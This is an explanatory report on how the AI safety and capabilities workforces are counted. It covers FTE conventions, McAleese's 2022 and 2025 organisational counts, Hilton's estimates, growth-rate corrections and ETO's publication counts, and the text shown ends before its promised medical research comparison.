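# How many people work on AI capabilities, AI safety, and medical and cancer research

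## What it means to count the people in a research field

People usually measure a research field's size by how many people work in it, although they could also use its funding or number of papers. In artificial intelligence (AI), they most often ask how many researchers make AI systems more capable and how many work to prevent those systems from doing serious harm. They then compare both numbers with the size of an older field, such as medical or cancer research. Funders and job-seekers use this comparison to judge where one more person would help, on the theory that easy progress is more likely to remain on a neglected problem.

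Nobody keeps a register of AI safety researchers. The published figures come from individuals and small groups, who each had to decide who belongs to the field, how much of the week a person must spend on it, and where to look for names. Two careful people can make these decisions differently, and one's count can be several times the other's even if neither made a mistake.

### People, jobs and full-time equivalents

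Government statisticians have dealt with the same difficulty since 1963, when experts from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, met in Frascati, Italy, and drew up common rules for surveys of research and development (R&D). The seventh edition of those rules, the *Frascati Manual 2015*, distinguishes two units that people often confuse in informal estimates.

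A headcount is the number of individuals who contribute to research, preferably counted on a single date. A full-time equivalent (FTE) measures effort. It is the hours a person spends on R&D in a period, usually a calendar year, divided by the hours a full-time worker conventionally works in that period. A full-time employee who spends 30% of the year on research counts as 0.3 FTE. Someone who works 40% of a full-time job, spends 60% of that time on research and is employed for only half the year counts as 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.12 FTE. By convention, nobody can count as more than 1 FTE in a year, however many hours they work.

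Headcounts and full-time equivalents (FTE) are both necessary because research is the main job of some people and a sideline for others. Counting only people whose main job is research understates the effort, since it leaves out the professor who teaches half the week, but counting everyone who does any research overstates it. The OECD therefore sets a rough floor at 0.1 FTE, about 20 working days a year, and leaves people below it out of both totals. Adding up headcounts across employers also gives a total closer to the number of jobs than the number of people, because a professor who consults for two companies can be counted three times.

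The OECD defines researchers as "professionals engaged in the conception or creation of new knowledge". Technicians carry out scientific and technical tasks, normally under a researcher's supervision, and other supporting staff include craftsmen, secretaries and administrators who serve a project directly. An accountant who works for one research team counts as R&D personnel, but the company's general accounts department does not. People are classified by the task they perform, not by job title, degree or seniority. In an AI company, an engineer who devises a new training method would be a researcher on this definition, and one who keeps the computers running would be a technician.

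Estimates of AI safety staff rarely follow these categories. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023), an estimate for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, used FTE but counted researchers, engineers and other staff together if they seemed to work directly on the problem. It left out people still training for such a career. Such a figure includes more kinds of staff than a count of researchers in the OECD's sense, so comparisons with official statistics need to allow for the difference.

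### What counts as safety work, and what as capabilities work

AI safety is work meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems. In the narrow sense, it covers only catastrophic or existential harm, meaning a disaster on the scale of human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Hilton used this narrow sense and counted only time spent directly on the risk. He excluded much other work on AI safety and ethics that may reduce the risk indirectly, though he admitted that the boundary was hard to draw.

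The broad sense also includes ordinary failures, such as systems that break on unfamiliar data, discriminate against a group or leak private information. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology uses a definition near this broad sense. It covers research on getting AI systems to perform their intended functions in real use with few adverse side effects, including work on robustness against malicious inputs, explainability, bias and the alignment of AI systems with human values. But ETO leaves out most research on privacy-preserving machine learning and is less likely to include papers on public policy. A person who writes about treaties to limit dangerous AI could therefore be in the field under Hilton's narrow definition but not under ETO's broad one.

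Technical AI safety is the scientific and engineering work, which consists of alignment, evaluations that test models for dangerous behaviour, and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model). Non-technical AI safety is policy, governance, strategy and advocacy work on the same risks. Some published totals include both kinds of work and others include only the technical kind, often under the same name.

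AI capabilities research is work that makes AI systems able to do more, and it can be defined narrowly or broadly. The narrow definition includes only work that advances the best systems. Most of that work takes place at frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) estimated that top AI companies had on the order of 5,000 researchers. It also reported that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, had 8 million users in April 2025. Hardly anyone would call all 8 million capabilities researchers, but an estimator still has to decide whether to include academics, engineers at smaller companies and people who build products on existing models, and the total would fall somewhere between the two figures.

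Some work also counts as both safety and capabilities work. Training a model to follow instructions more faithfully makes it less likely to do something harmful and makes it a better product. Hilton dealt with one such case by leaving out engineers who build AI systems that safety researchers might use but whose main purpose is something else. That rule is defensible, though others would be too. A ratio that compares safety in the narrow sense with capabilities in the broad sense is hard to defend, because part of the gap comes from the definitions.

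### Where the numbers come from

The most common method for AI safety is the organisational count, in which the estimator lists the organisations in the field, works out the number of relevant staff at each from team pages, databases or enquiries, and adds up the numbers. This works well for a small institute with a clear purpose but badly for a university department where three people out of fifty study the subject, and it can miss researchers whose employers never describe their work as AI safety. Hilton noted that his figure could be too low because AI Watch, a database of people and organisations in the field, might lack some organisations, or too high because it might list people more than once or keep those who had left. Affiliates are a likely source of double counting, because a researcher with a post at one institute and a fellowship at another can appear on both websites.

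Official labour and R&D statistics have far better coverage, since governments survey employers on a large scale and by fixed rules. In the United States, one main source is the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics*, which counts jobs by the work people do, whatever their training. It leaves out the self-employed and counts a half-time job the same as a full-time one. Each release pools three years of data, so a sudden change in staffing shows only gradually, which matters a lot for a field as young as AI safety. The Bureau's separate payroll survey counts a person with two jobs twice. The larger obstacle is that the job classification has a separate occupation for medical scientists but not for AI safety researchers, so a computer scientist who studies how to control AI systems is counted in the same category as one who makes them more powerful.

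Publications offer a way round this, since a paper shows what its authors worked on. The analyst chooses a body of papers, identifies those on the subject and counts either the papers or their authors. ETO staff first labelled articles by hand as AI safety or not, then used keywords and similar clues to label many more, and trained a classifier on the result. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* acknowledges that the classifier sometimes includes articles that do not belong. It also covers only articles in English. More basically, much of the work never becomes a paper. Google's technical report on its Gemini 1.5 model lists 1,135 contributors, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* found no comparable detail for Anthropic or xAI.

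A count depends as much on which papers analysts search as on how they define the field. *Whose Safety?* (2026) looked at papers accepted by selected machine-learning and ethics venues and found that AI safety grew from 34 papers in 2020, or 0.5% of the total, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. A search of every journal that publishes applied AI would have a different total and a different share. Double counting occurs when analysts break totals down by country or organisation. ETO credits an article to every country and organisation with an author on it, so a paper written jointly at Carnegie Mellon and Tsinghua counts once for each university and once each for the United States and China.

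The number of papers is also a poor guide to the number of people in a field. If 100 papers have five authors each, they list 500 names, but if each author wrote two and a half of the papers on average, only 200 different people wrote them. Some of those people will have worked on the subject all year, and others for only two weeks.

Online career profiles, especially on LinkedIn, include people who never publish. In *How much technical talent is there?*, Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) used these profiles to look for machine-learning researchers at 403 consultancies with 3,269,000 employees in total. They combined three keyword filters with three language models that read the profiles, and tested this method on 585 profiles that human reviewers had already judged. It correctly identified 79% of the experts (sensitivity) and correctly rejected 93% of the others (specificity).

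Those rates are less reassuring when experts are rare in the population. Wrongly accepting 7% of 3.3 million people would produce well over 200,000 false experts. To avoid this, Schons and colleagues started with an assumed share of experts for each firm size, averaging 0.1% in the largest firms, and adjusted it using the profiles. They estimated that there were 1,121 experts, with an 80% interval from 252 to 3,165. The result depends heavily on the starting assumption, as their trial on AI companies showed. At OpenAI, the six filters and models separately found between 175 and 845 people, but the combined estimate was 96. For Anthropic, where only the keyword filters were available, the estimate was 9 out of 2,000 staff. Schons and colleagues called that figure implausibly low and attributed it to assumptions that suited consultancies but not frontier laboratories.

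Counts based on LinkedIn profiles also have simpler problems. In some regions few people use LinkedIn, and people exaggerate on their profiles. An out-of-date profile can place someone at a former employer, and a person who lists two current jobs may appear under both employers.

### Arithmetic with guesses

When no source gives a direct count, people use a Fermi estimate, a rough figure calculated from several guessed quantities. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) contains one for a workforce that does not exist yet, AI systems as good as expert researchers. OpenAI can generate roughly 10 trillion tokens a day (a token is a fragment of text, often part of a word). On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent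 of 20 million researchers. The paper allows for a tenfold error either way in the tokens per day of work, so the result could be anywhere from 2 million to 200 million. The estimate also assumes that expert-level systems would cost about as much to run as today's.

Hilton hoped that the errors in his own estimate would roughly cancel. They may partly cancel if they are independent. Suppose an estimate multiplies three guesses, each equally likely to be too high or too low by a factor of two. The product is off by a factor of eight only if all three err in the same direction, which happens one time in four. Otherwise it is off by a factor of two. But an estimator who defines safety work too narrowly will undercount at every organisation on the list, and adding more organisations won't correct this.

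Estimators often show their uncertainty with a 90% interval, a range they believe has a 90% chance of containing the true value. If someone judges their own uncertainty well, about eighteen of every twenty such intervals they give will contain the true value. The interval expresses a person's judgement, so a narrow one may reflect good data or merely confidence. It also depends on how the field is defined, so an interval of 200 to 1,000 for safety work in the narrow sense doesn't account for the possibility that the reader had the broad sense in mind.

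When estimates of the same quantity differ by multiples, the geometric mean is often a better way to combine them than the ordinary average. For two numbers it is the square root of their product, and for three it is the cube root. The geometric mean of 100 and 900 is √(100 × 900) = 300, which is three times the lower guess and a third of the higher. The ordinary average is 500, which is proportionally much closer to the higher guess because large numbers dominate a sum. Hilton used the geometric mean to combine three estimates. It reduces the effect of one extreme guess, but it doesn't correct the error when all the guesses are based on the same incomplete list.

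### One laboratory, three answers

Even when the facts are known exactly, a headcount can depend heavily on the counting rule. In a hypothetical laboratory with 1,000 staff, 400 are researchers and engineers. Of those 400, 60 work full-time on safety teams, and 100 others spend a fifth of their time on safety. All the remaining research time goes into capabilities.

The laboratory has 60 safety staff if people are counted by main job. Counting by effort gives 60 + (100 × 0.2) = 80 full-time equivalents. Counting everyone who does an appreciable amount of safety work gives 160 people.

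| Rule | Safety | Share of all 1,000 staff | Share of the 400 researchers and engineers | Capabilities for each unit of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main job | 60 people | 6% | 15% | 5.7 |
| Effort | 80 FTE | 8% | 20% | 4.0 |
| Headcount | 160 people | 16% | 40% | 2.1 |

A critic of the laboratory could correctly say that 6% of its people work on safety, and its press office could correctly say 40%. The last column also depends on the counting rule. The headcount rule counts the 100 people who divide their time under both safety and capabilities, so the laboratory seems to have 500 researchers and engineers instead of 400. The main-job rule gives 400, with 60 for safety and 340 for capabilities, but it counts all of those 100 people's time as capabilities work. The FTE figures, 80 for safety and 320 for capabilities, also add up to 400 and divide the time as the staff spend it.

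Headcounts are also sensitive to small changes in how people divide their time. If the 100 people who spend a fifth of their time on safety cut that to a twentieth, they would fall below the OECD's floor and the headcount would drop from 160 to 60. The time spent on safety would fall much less, from the equivalent of 80 full-time people to 65.

An outsider can seldom choose between these rules. The company's website may list its safety teams, which gives a count of 60. The author lists on its safety papers might add many of the other 100 people, but they wouldn't show that each person spent only a day a week on safety. Arriving at 80 requires knowing how the staff spend their time, and an outsider has to get that information from the company.

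## Counting AI safety staff by organisation: 400 people in 2022, 1,100 in 2025

Before 2022, most figures for the number of people working on AI safety were guesses by people who knew the field personally. In 2017, 80,000 Hours thought that fewer than 100 people in the world were working on how to make AI safe, as quoted in Gavin Leech's *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the charity, later put the number for 2017 at about 30. The news site Vox gave about 50 full-time technical workers for 2020, and a presentation from 2021 gave fewer than 100. By 2022, estimates ranged from about 100 to 300. Todd estimated 100, based on about ten groups with about ten researchers each. One forum post estimated about 150, and another 100 to 200. 80,000 Hours estimated 300, with a 90% interval from 100 to 1,500.

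The rise in these figures is a poor measure of growth because they don't all count the same thing. Vox's figure covers only technical work, while 80,000 Hours' includes governance. A broader definition could also add many more people. In 2021, about 450 of the roughly 2,000 "highly engaged" members of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, were working on AI safety. Presumably many of them were part-timers, students or organisers, whom a count of full-time researchers would exclude.

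### McAleese's table of 2022

In 2022, Stephen McAleese replaced the guesses with a list of organisations, giving a best estimate and a 95% interval for each. He used the narrow definition of AI safety and left out subjects such as the safety of self-driving cars. He called everyone who did this work a researcher, including engineers and analysts, and counted them in full-time equivalents (FTE). He took the numbers from staff pages where he could. Otherwise he asked people at the organisation, counted the people who had written safety publications or, as a last resort, looked at LinkedIn.

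His technical table lists 197 people at 21 named organisations and research groups, and 80 more, over a quarter of the total, in a row called "Other". That row began as a count of authors on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical safety research. A commenter objected that four or five of the most prominent authors were already counted under their employers. McAleese then looked up everyone who had posted there in the previous six months and kept only those who worked at none of the listed organisations. They included independent researchers, people on training programmes and students writing theses on AI safety.

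McAleese's best estimates were 277 technical researchers, with a range from 99 to 558, and 86 non-technical researchers, with a range from 41 to 203. These add up to 363, but he rounded them to 300 and 100, which is why the total is known as 400.

McAleese was less sure of the non-technical number. One commenter thought 55 was more accurate, because several institutes on the list did little work on existential risk. The commenter had heard that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the Georgetown institute behind ETO, had well under ten safety researchers. McAleese kept his estimate of ten because the centre had published over 20 papers that year and about half seemed relevant. He did lower his estimate for Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, from ten to four, and he removed two organisations that seemed to have no full-time researchers.

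The ranges around the totals are too wide if the errors are independent, because McAleese added up all the lower bounds and all the upper bounds. For the technical total to be 99, all 22 rows would have to be at the bottom of their intervals. In a symmetrical 95% interval, the true number has a 2.5% chance of falling below the lower bound. The chance of this happening in two independent rows is 1 in 1,600, and in 22 rows it is practically zero.

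The usual way to combine independent errors is to square them, add the squares and take the square root. In the technical table, the gap between the best estimate and the lower bound is 65 people for the "Other" row, 20 for the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, and 15 or fewer for every other row. These gaps add up to 178, which gives a lower bound of 99 for the best estimate of 277. Combining them by their squares gives about 74, which raises the lower bound to about 203. The gaps on the upper side add up to 281 but combine to about 97, which lowers the upper bound to 374. The same calculation narrows the range for non-technical staff from 41–203 to about 70–128.

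These narrower ranges would understate the uncertainty, because McAleese applied the same idea of relevant work to every organisation, so his errors are not fully independent. The appropriate range for the technical total is wider than 203–374 but narrower than 99–558.

### Hilton's three methods

80,000 Hours published its own revised figure in January 2023. Hilton used three sources, including McAleese's table, and estimated from each how many people worked on technical safety and how many on governance and strategy.

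Hilton's first source was the AI Watch database, which Issa Rice develops. He looked at how many staff and researchers it listed for each organisation, then judged how many of them worked directly on existential risk, because AI Watch is only a loose guide to who does safety work. For organisations trying to build human-level AI, Rice tries to add only the safety staff, but if he can't identify them, he adds everyone. He also cautions that a listing mostly indicates that a person or organisation has links to certain communities and claims to work on safety, and that it involves no assessment of the work.

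The second method came from Leech, who tried to include academics missing from lists of safety organisations. He estimated what proportion of academic work was relevant to AI safety. Hilton adjusted the proportion for computer science to fit his own definition and made a similar estimate for the rest of academia. In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, Leech said he was highly confident that academics in neighbouring fields made a notable contribution, but not at all confident in the particular numbers.

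For the third method, Hilton moved a few of McAleese's organisations between categories and otherwise kept the table much as it was.

| Method | Technical: mean and 90% interval | Governance and strategy: mean and 90% interval | Both means added |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Watch | 196 (76–536) | 151 (51–359) | 347 |
| Leech's method | 580 (125–1,848) | 100 (48–268) | 680 |
| McAleese's table | 267 (110–552) | 81 (36–193) | 348 |

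Hilton combined the three estimates for each type of work by taking their geometric mean. For technical work, estimates of 196, 580 and 267 give 312. For governance, estimates of 151, 100 and 81 give 107. The total is 419, which Hilton reported as around 400, with about three quarters in technical work. Ordinary averages would have given 348 and 111, or 458 in total before rounding. The difference comes mostly from Leech's high technical estimate.

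AI Watch and McAleese's table give almost identical totals, 347 and 348, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Their counts of governance staff differ by nearly a factor of two, and both start from organisations already associated with AI safety, so they tend to miss people who work elsewhere. Leech's method is meant to correct for this and gives nearly twice as many people. Its interval for technical work runs from 125 to 1,848, so it gives reason to suspect that the other counts miss many academics but is little help in estimating how many.

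Hilton's interval for the total was 200 to 1,000. He assumed that the estimates were roughly lognormal, so each was equally likely to be too high or too low by a given factor. On that assumption, combining three methods with independent errors would give an interval of roughly 260 to 680. If the methods shared all their errors, the interval would be roughly 150 to 1,150. Hilton's interval is wider than the first and narrower than the second, which seems right because the methods partly depend on the same lists.

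Hilton's 400 also leaves out people who worked on other problems that might affect the risk from AI, such as preventing war between great powers, improving how institutions make decisions and building the effective altruism movement. He made a separate estimate for complementary roles, meaning support staff at relevant organisations. He calculated the ratio of researchers to all staff at organisations with enough data in AI Watch, then applied it to the whole field. The mean was 770, which he rounded to 800, but the estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% interval from 2 to 2,357.

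Someone who added 400 and 800 would get 1,200 people for early 2023, more than McAleese found in 2025, and might conclude that the field had shrunk.

The charity raised its figure from 300 to 400 in December 2022. Hilton presented the change as an improved estimate and did not claim that the field had grown by a third. He had spent three or four hours on the old estimate and about two days on the new one. He thought more work would not be worthwhile, because the field was highly neglected at either size and most of the remaining uncertainty was about definitions. That is reasonable for judging whether the field is small, but less so for calculating a growth rate, as people later did with 400 as the starting point.

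In March 2024, Vaipan, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, asked how the figure of 400 had changed now that so many new organisations had appeared. McAleese replied by extrapolating from his 2022 model, in which the number of technical researchers grew by 28% a year. At that rate, 400 would become about 580 after a year and a half. He suspected that academia had grown faster than the new organisations, in which case the true number could be much higher.

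### The count of 2025

McAleese made a new list in September 2025 for *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. He initially counted 645 technical FTE at 70 organisations, 620 of them at the 68 that were still active, and 489 non-technical FTE at 45 organisations. He rounded the technical and non-technical totals to 600 and 500, which gives 1,100.

McAleese found organisations using Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes reports. Ryan Kidd of MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, gave him further data. McAleese then looked through each organisation's website, team page, LinkedIn and publications himself, and settled on a number that he described as an intuitive guess. For large companies, he also considered how many people their published research agendas might require.

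The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests AI models, has the largest technical entry, with 50 FTE. It has another 25 in the non-technical table, where the European AI Office has the largest entry, with 50. Orthogonal and Luthien have only one person each, and a few individual researchers have their own rows.

The original technical table lists Apart Research twice, once with 10 FTE and once with 40, and its rows add up to 649, four more than the printed total. McAleese told a commenter that the duplicate was a mistake and later replaced the two rows with a single entry of 30, which reduced the technical total to 629, or 604 at active organisations. He also raised the non-technical figures to 500 FTE at 49 organisations. None of these changes affects the rounded total of 1,100.

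Of the 114 separate entries in the two 2025 tables, 42 are exactly 5 or 10. Organisations don't come in round sizes that often, so many of these must be rough guesses. In 2022 McAleese gave an interval for each estimate, but the 2025 tables contain none, and the total of 1,100 has no published margin of error.

The technical count includes some staff who don't do technical research. It counts 20 FTE at MATS, 18 at Constellation and 10 at the London Initiative for AI Safety. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a 2026 career guide, describes MATS as a fellowship and the other two as providers of shared offices and event space. These organisations may host many researchers, but Hilton would probably have put many of the organisations' own staff under complementary roles. Together, the three account for 48 FTE, about 8% of the technical total.

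McAleese also seems to have widened his definition a little since 2022. Asked whether the new count covered only the risk that AI systems pursue the wrong goals, he said the technical organisations worked on a variety of risks, including misuse. Several of them are companies that sell security for AI systems. He included organisations that focused on the safety of human-level AI or contributed significantly to it, a rule that left much to his judgement.

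### How fast the field has grown

If the field had 400 people in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, it became 2.75 times as large in three years, which is growth of about 40% a year. But McAleese fitted an exponential curve to the number of technical staff from 2010 to 2025 and found growth of 21% a year. Using the same method, he found that the number of technical organisations grew by 24% a year.

One reason for the gap is that the 21% covers only technical work, and non-technical work seems to have grown much faster. Before rounding, McAleese's technical count rose from 277 to 604, or about 30% a year, and his non-technical count rose from 86 to 489, or 78% a year. He put non-technical growth at about 30% a year, but he derived that figure from a straight line. A straight line adds the same number of people every year, so its percentage growth falls as the field gets larger.

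That still leaves a difference between 30% and 21% for technical staff. Much of it probably arises because McAleese had no headcounts for earlier years and assumed that every organisation had always been as large as it was in 2025. For example, this gives Google DeepMind 30 FTE safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded. The same method gives a total of 56 FTE for 2015. A commenter who had been around at the time guessed that there were at most 30 people, and McAleese agreed that his own figure was too high.

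Numbers that are too high in the early years flatten the curve, so the fitted 21% probably understates past growth. In 2022 McAleese instead assumed that each organisation grew steadily from its founding to its size at the time, and the fitted rate was 28%. That assumption is also imperfect, because some organisations hire quickly and then stop. The curve he fitted in 2022 put the technical field at 484 people in 2025, about 20% below the 604 he found.

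The same assumption affects the end of the curve. Another commenter noticed that growth seemed to level off in 2025 and suggested the curve might be S-shaped. McAleese replied that it was only September, so organisations that would start later in the year were missing. Another explanation is that, under his method, the total rises only when a new organisation starts. If an organisation from 2016 doubled its staff in 2025, the graph would add the extra people to every year since 2016 and show no increase in 2025.

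Wider coverage is harder to separate from growth. An organisation that appears only in the 2025 tables may be new, or McAleese may have overlooked it in 2022. His tables give founding dates, so the two cases can be separated. The figures below use the corrected technical table and the original non-technical one.

| | Technical | Non-technical |
|---|---|---|
| **2022:** organisations listed by name | 197 | 76 |
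| **2022:** "Other" | 80 | 10 |
| **2025:** organisations that were also on the 2022 list | 223 | 166 |
| **2025:** organisations that existed by 2022 but were not on that list by name | 143 | 128 |
| **2025:** organisations that started in 2023 or later | 238 | 195 |

New organisations account for most of the increase. The UK AI Security Institute, the evaluation groups METR and Apollo Research, and the interpretability company Goodfire together have 129 FTE, and McAleese dates all four to 2023 or 2024. The technical organisations he named in 2022 together grew only from 197 people to 223. Some, such as Anthropic, expanded a lot, but three closed or stopped doing technical work, and he lowered his estimates for several others.

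Wider coverage could explain about a quarter of the increase in staff. If the organisations missing from the 2022 list already had their 2025 staff in 2022, there would have been 197 + 143 = 340 technical and 76 + 128 = 204 non-technical people that year, or 544 in all. McAleese's published estimates for 2022 add up to 363, so coverage would account for 181 of the 730 additional people in the 2025 tables, which total 1,093. Annual growth would fall from 44% to 26%, because all 181 people belong in the starting figure.

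This calculation probably overcorrects, since most of the missing organisations must have been smaller in 2022. But some of the increase at organisations on both lists comes from more generous counting. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, at Cambridge, went from 4 people to 25, and its work on existential risk is unlikely to have grown sixfold in three years. The two lists seem to support only a range for growth, of 26% to 44% a year. For technical staff alone, the same correction lowers the rate from 30% to 21%. This matches the fitted curve partly because both calculations assume that older organisations were already at their 2025 size in earlier years.

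Growth can look even faster when the estimates being compared come from different people. 80,000 Hours writes that the field grew by 3,000% in eight years, from a few dozen people in 2017 to more than a thousand in 2025, or about 54% a year. It took the 2017 figure from a quick guess by Todd and the 2025 figure from McAleese's list. McAleese's own 2025 table shows growth of only 24% a year, from 110 technical FTE in 2017 to 604 in 2025. His 2017 figure is too high for the reason already given, and Todd's may have been too low.

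### Who is missing and who shouldn't be there

The most important objection to the 2025 count came from a researcher at CHAI, who commented that McAleese had counted people at AI safety organisations rather than people working on AI safety. The count therefore misses many people who work on safety at organisations that don't describe themselves that way, especially in universities. It also includes some employees of safety organisations who don't work on safety, but the researcher expected it to miss more people than it wrongly included.

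McAleese agreed that he was using staff at safety organisations as a proxy for the size of the field. His count leaves out, to use his example, someone who thinks of herself as a language-model researcher and divides her time between ordinary benchmarks and new alignment methods. He said he might add an "other" category, like the one he had in 2022. The CHAI researcher answered that the count was also missing some academics who work on safety more or less full-time but don't use the label.

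The same researcher noticed that many Chinese groups were missing, including some that openly call themselves AI safety groups. The technical table has only one group at a Chinese university, Yaodong Yang's at Peking University, with 10 FTE. The non-technical table has more Chinese organisations, but it is quite possible that someone searching mainly in English would miss a large part of China's technical work. Other commenters named missing policy organisations, including Good Ancestors, Pour Demain and the Centre for Future Generations, and one thought that dozens of organisations were missing. McAleese replied that he had not come across the ones they named and would work on including them.

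McAleese estimated that CHAI had 10 FTE, while the researcher estimated 18 technical staff. McAleese's 2022 estimate was 25. The estimates vary this much even though CHAI has a public list of its members. Outsiders have much less information about OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so it isn't surprising that he also had trouble estimating their technical FTE (15, 40 and 30 respectively). Commenters said that his figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind looked low.

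A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre objected instead that the estimate overcounted its staff. The researcher said the centre's 25 people covered a very broad range of topics in ethics, governance and the humanities, and that perhaps a quarter of them worked on governance of the most powerful future systems, which would make about 6 FTE. The researcher expected similar overcounting at other broad institutes, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, which has 15 people. McAleese said he had tried to guess the relevant fraction at each organisation and might have guessed too high, and he offered to lower the Leverhulme figure.

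Using 18 for CHAI would add 8 people to the technical count, while using 6 for the Leverhulme Centre would remove 19 from the non-technical count. The technical total is probably too low, mainly because it undercounts academics and omits some groups. The non-technical total could be too high or too low, because it omits some policy organisations but several of its larger entries are for broad institutes that work only partly on catastrophic risk.

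One commenter tried to estimate the undercount from McAleese's revisions. McAleese's 2022 model had fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, but his 2025 estimate for the same year was more than 100. The commenter noted that the revisions were consistently upward, as they would be if McAleese kept discovering people who had already been in the field for years. If so, the latest count should also be too low, and the true number is perhaps 50 to 100% higher.

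McAleese said he revised the figures because he had added organisations and changed his assumption about their past sizes. His tables show that the new assumption explains nearly all of the change for 2016. The 2025 table implies 108 technical FTE in 2016, and 104 of them were at organisations that he had already listed in 2022 but now counted at their modern size.

The evidence of an undercount is stronger for 2022. Older organisations missing from that year's list account for 143 technical FTE, or 52% of the 277 he counted at the time. His "Other" row may have included up to 80 of these people, which would reduce the undercount to 63, or 23%. Both percentages are also too high if the organisations have grown since. A similar error in 2025 would put the technical field at roughly 740 to 920 people instead of 604, which is meaningfully higher but still mostly below the commenter's range.

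### "A few thousand" in 2026

By February 2026, 80,000 Hours had a higher estimate. In *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, Qureshi (2026) cites the count of 1,100 but thinks it may be too low because it only includes organisations that explicitly brand themselves as working on AI safety. She estimates that a few thousand people focus on the most important risks from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can compete with people at almost all intellectual work.

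The reason is good, although McAleese was slightly less strict than it suggests. His tables include the Ada Lovelace Institute and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, neither of which is primarily an AI safety organisation. Qureshi doesn't explain how she got from 1,100 to a few thousand. Her definition may also be broader, because the problems she is concerned with include people using AI to seize or keep extreme power, and someone who works on that might not be counted in a list of AI safety organisations.

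Todd had reached a similar view. When a reader of his newsletter asked whether anyone had analysed how many people worked on the different risks, he replied that 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates from a superforecaster, someone with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, but that they were still unpublished. From his knowledge of the organisations, he was "pretty confident" that thousands of people, not tens of thousands, worked on misalignment, the risk that AI systems pursue goals their makers didn't intend. His opinion is informed, but it is much like the guesses from before 2022, and nobody else can check it.

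McAleese's numbers are consistent with a field of a few thousand people, but only near the bottom of the range that phrase suggests. If he missed as many people as the most pessimistic commenter thought, and the same was true of non-technical staff, the field had 1,650 to 2,200 people in September 2025. Five more months of growth at 26% to 44% a year would bring it to about 1,800 to 2,600. It would reach 4,000 or 5,000 only if he had missed far more people or if the field were defined more broadly.

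As an independent check, the 80,000 Hours career guide says that nearly 1,000 people who took courses at BlueDot Impact, a small organisation that teaches AI safety, now work full-time in the field. If the field had only 1,100 people, about nine in ten would have taken a course from an organisation that has existed only since 2021, which is hard to believe because many established researchers started before then. Either the field is considerably larger than 1,100, or BlueDot defines an AI safety job more loosely than McAleese does. The guide also cites an estimate that about 2,000 AI safety research fellows will train in 2026, which is also surprisingly many for a field of 1,100. Yet it still puts the field at "over a thousand" people in 2025, citing McAleese, so 80,000 Hours was using both figures in 2026.

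As of October 2026, there seems to be no newer public count of the whole field. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, a Bloomberg column from March, Olson (2026) roughly estimated that the people at AI companies who focus on safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred. Her estimate doesn't cover universities, governments or charities, where McAleese found most of his 1,100.

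## Counting AI safety research by its publications: about 2% of AI papers

Counting papers can reveal safety researchers at universities and companies that no list of safety organisations includes. The best-known counts come from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which uses a broad definition of AI safety. ETO estimated that researchers released about 45,000 articles on AI safety between 2018 and 2023. Annual output slightly more than quadrupled over the period, growing by 312%. These articles still made up only about 2% of AI research, because the rest of the field was growing too.

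### How ETO finds the papers

ETO searches the Merged Academic Corpus, which combines over 280 million journal articles, working papers and similar works from five databases. According to ETO's *Documentation*, an article counts as AI safety research if one model classifies it as being about AI and a second classifies it as being about safety.

ETO staff labelled 2,806 articles by hand to train the second model. Other researchers at the same Georgetown centre independently labelled 256 of them using the same written definition, and the two groups agreed on 75%.

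On a test set, 73.1% of the articles that the model classed as safety research really were (its precision), and it found 79.8% of all the safety articles (its recall). If both rates held for the whole corpus, the true number of safety articles would be 45,000 × 0.731 ÷ 0.798, or about 41,000.

But these rates probably don't hold across the whole corpus. The published scores imply that about 31% of the test articles were on safety and that the model wrongly accepted about 13% of the others. At that rate, it would have wrongly accepted almost 300,000 of the corpus's roughly 2.2 million AI articles, but it accepted only 45,000 in total. The test set must have been unusually hard, presumably because ETO had chosen many of the articles for their apparent connection to safety. The model's precision on ordinary AI papers is therefore unknown.

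ETO also requires safety to be an article's main subject, so a short impact assessment at the end of a paper on something else is not enough. It counts only research on the direct effects of a deployed system, so a study of how to stop a credit-scoring system from discriminating would qualify, but an article on how widespread AI might eventually destabilise governments would not. It excludes research agendas, although some people in the narrow field spend much of their time writing them.

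The restriction to English removes much Chinese work from the counts. ETO also warns, in its *Documentation* for the Research Almanac, the website where it publishes these figures, that it cannot know how much company and military research stays unpublished. In an earlier count of safety papers, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) noted that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had decided not to publish most of its work for security reasons, and that many other ideas appeared only on blogs.

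### Newer figures and other estimates

ETO has since updated the Almanac to cover 2019 to 2024. The new page gives no worldwide total for AI safety, but its country figures are enough to calculate one. ETO lists 11,829 articles with at least one American author and says they are 21% of the total, which makes the total about 56,000. The Chinese figures, 6,772 articles and 12%, give the same result.

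The new share is a rougher estimate. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* counts nearly 200,000 articles on AI and medicine, or roughly 10% of AI research in English. That implies about 2 million AI articles, of which 56,000 would be 2.8%.

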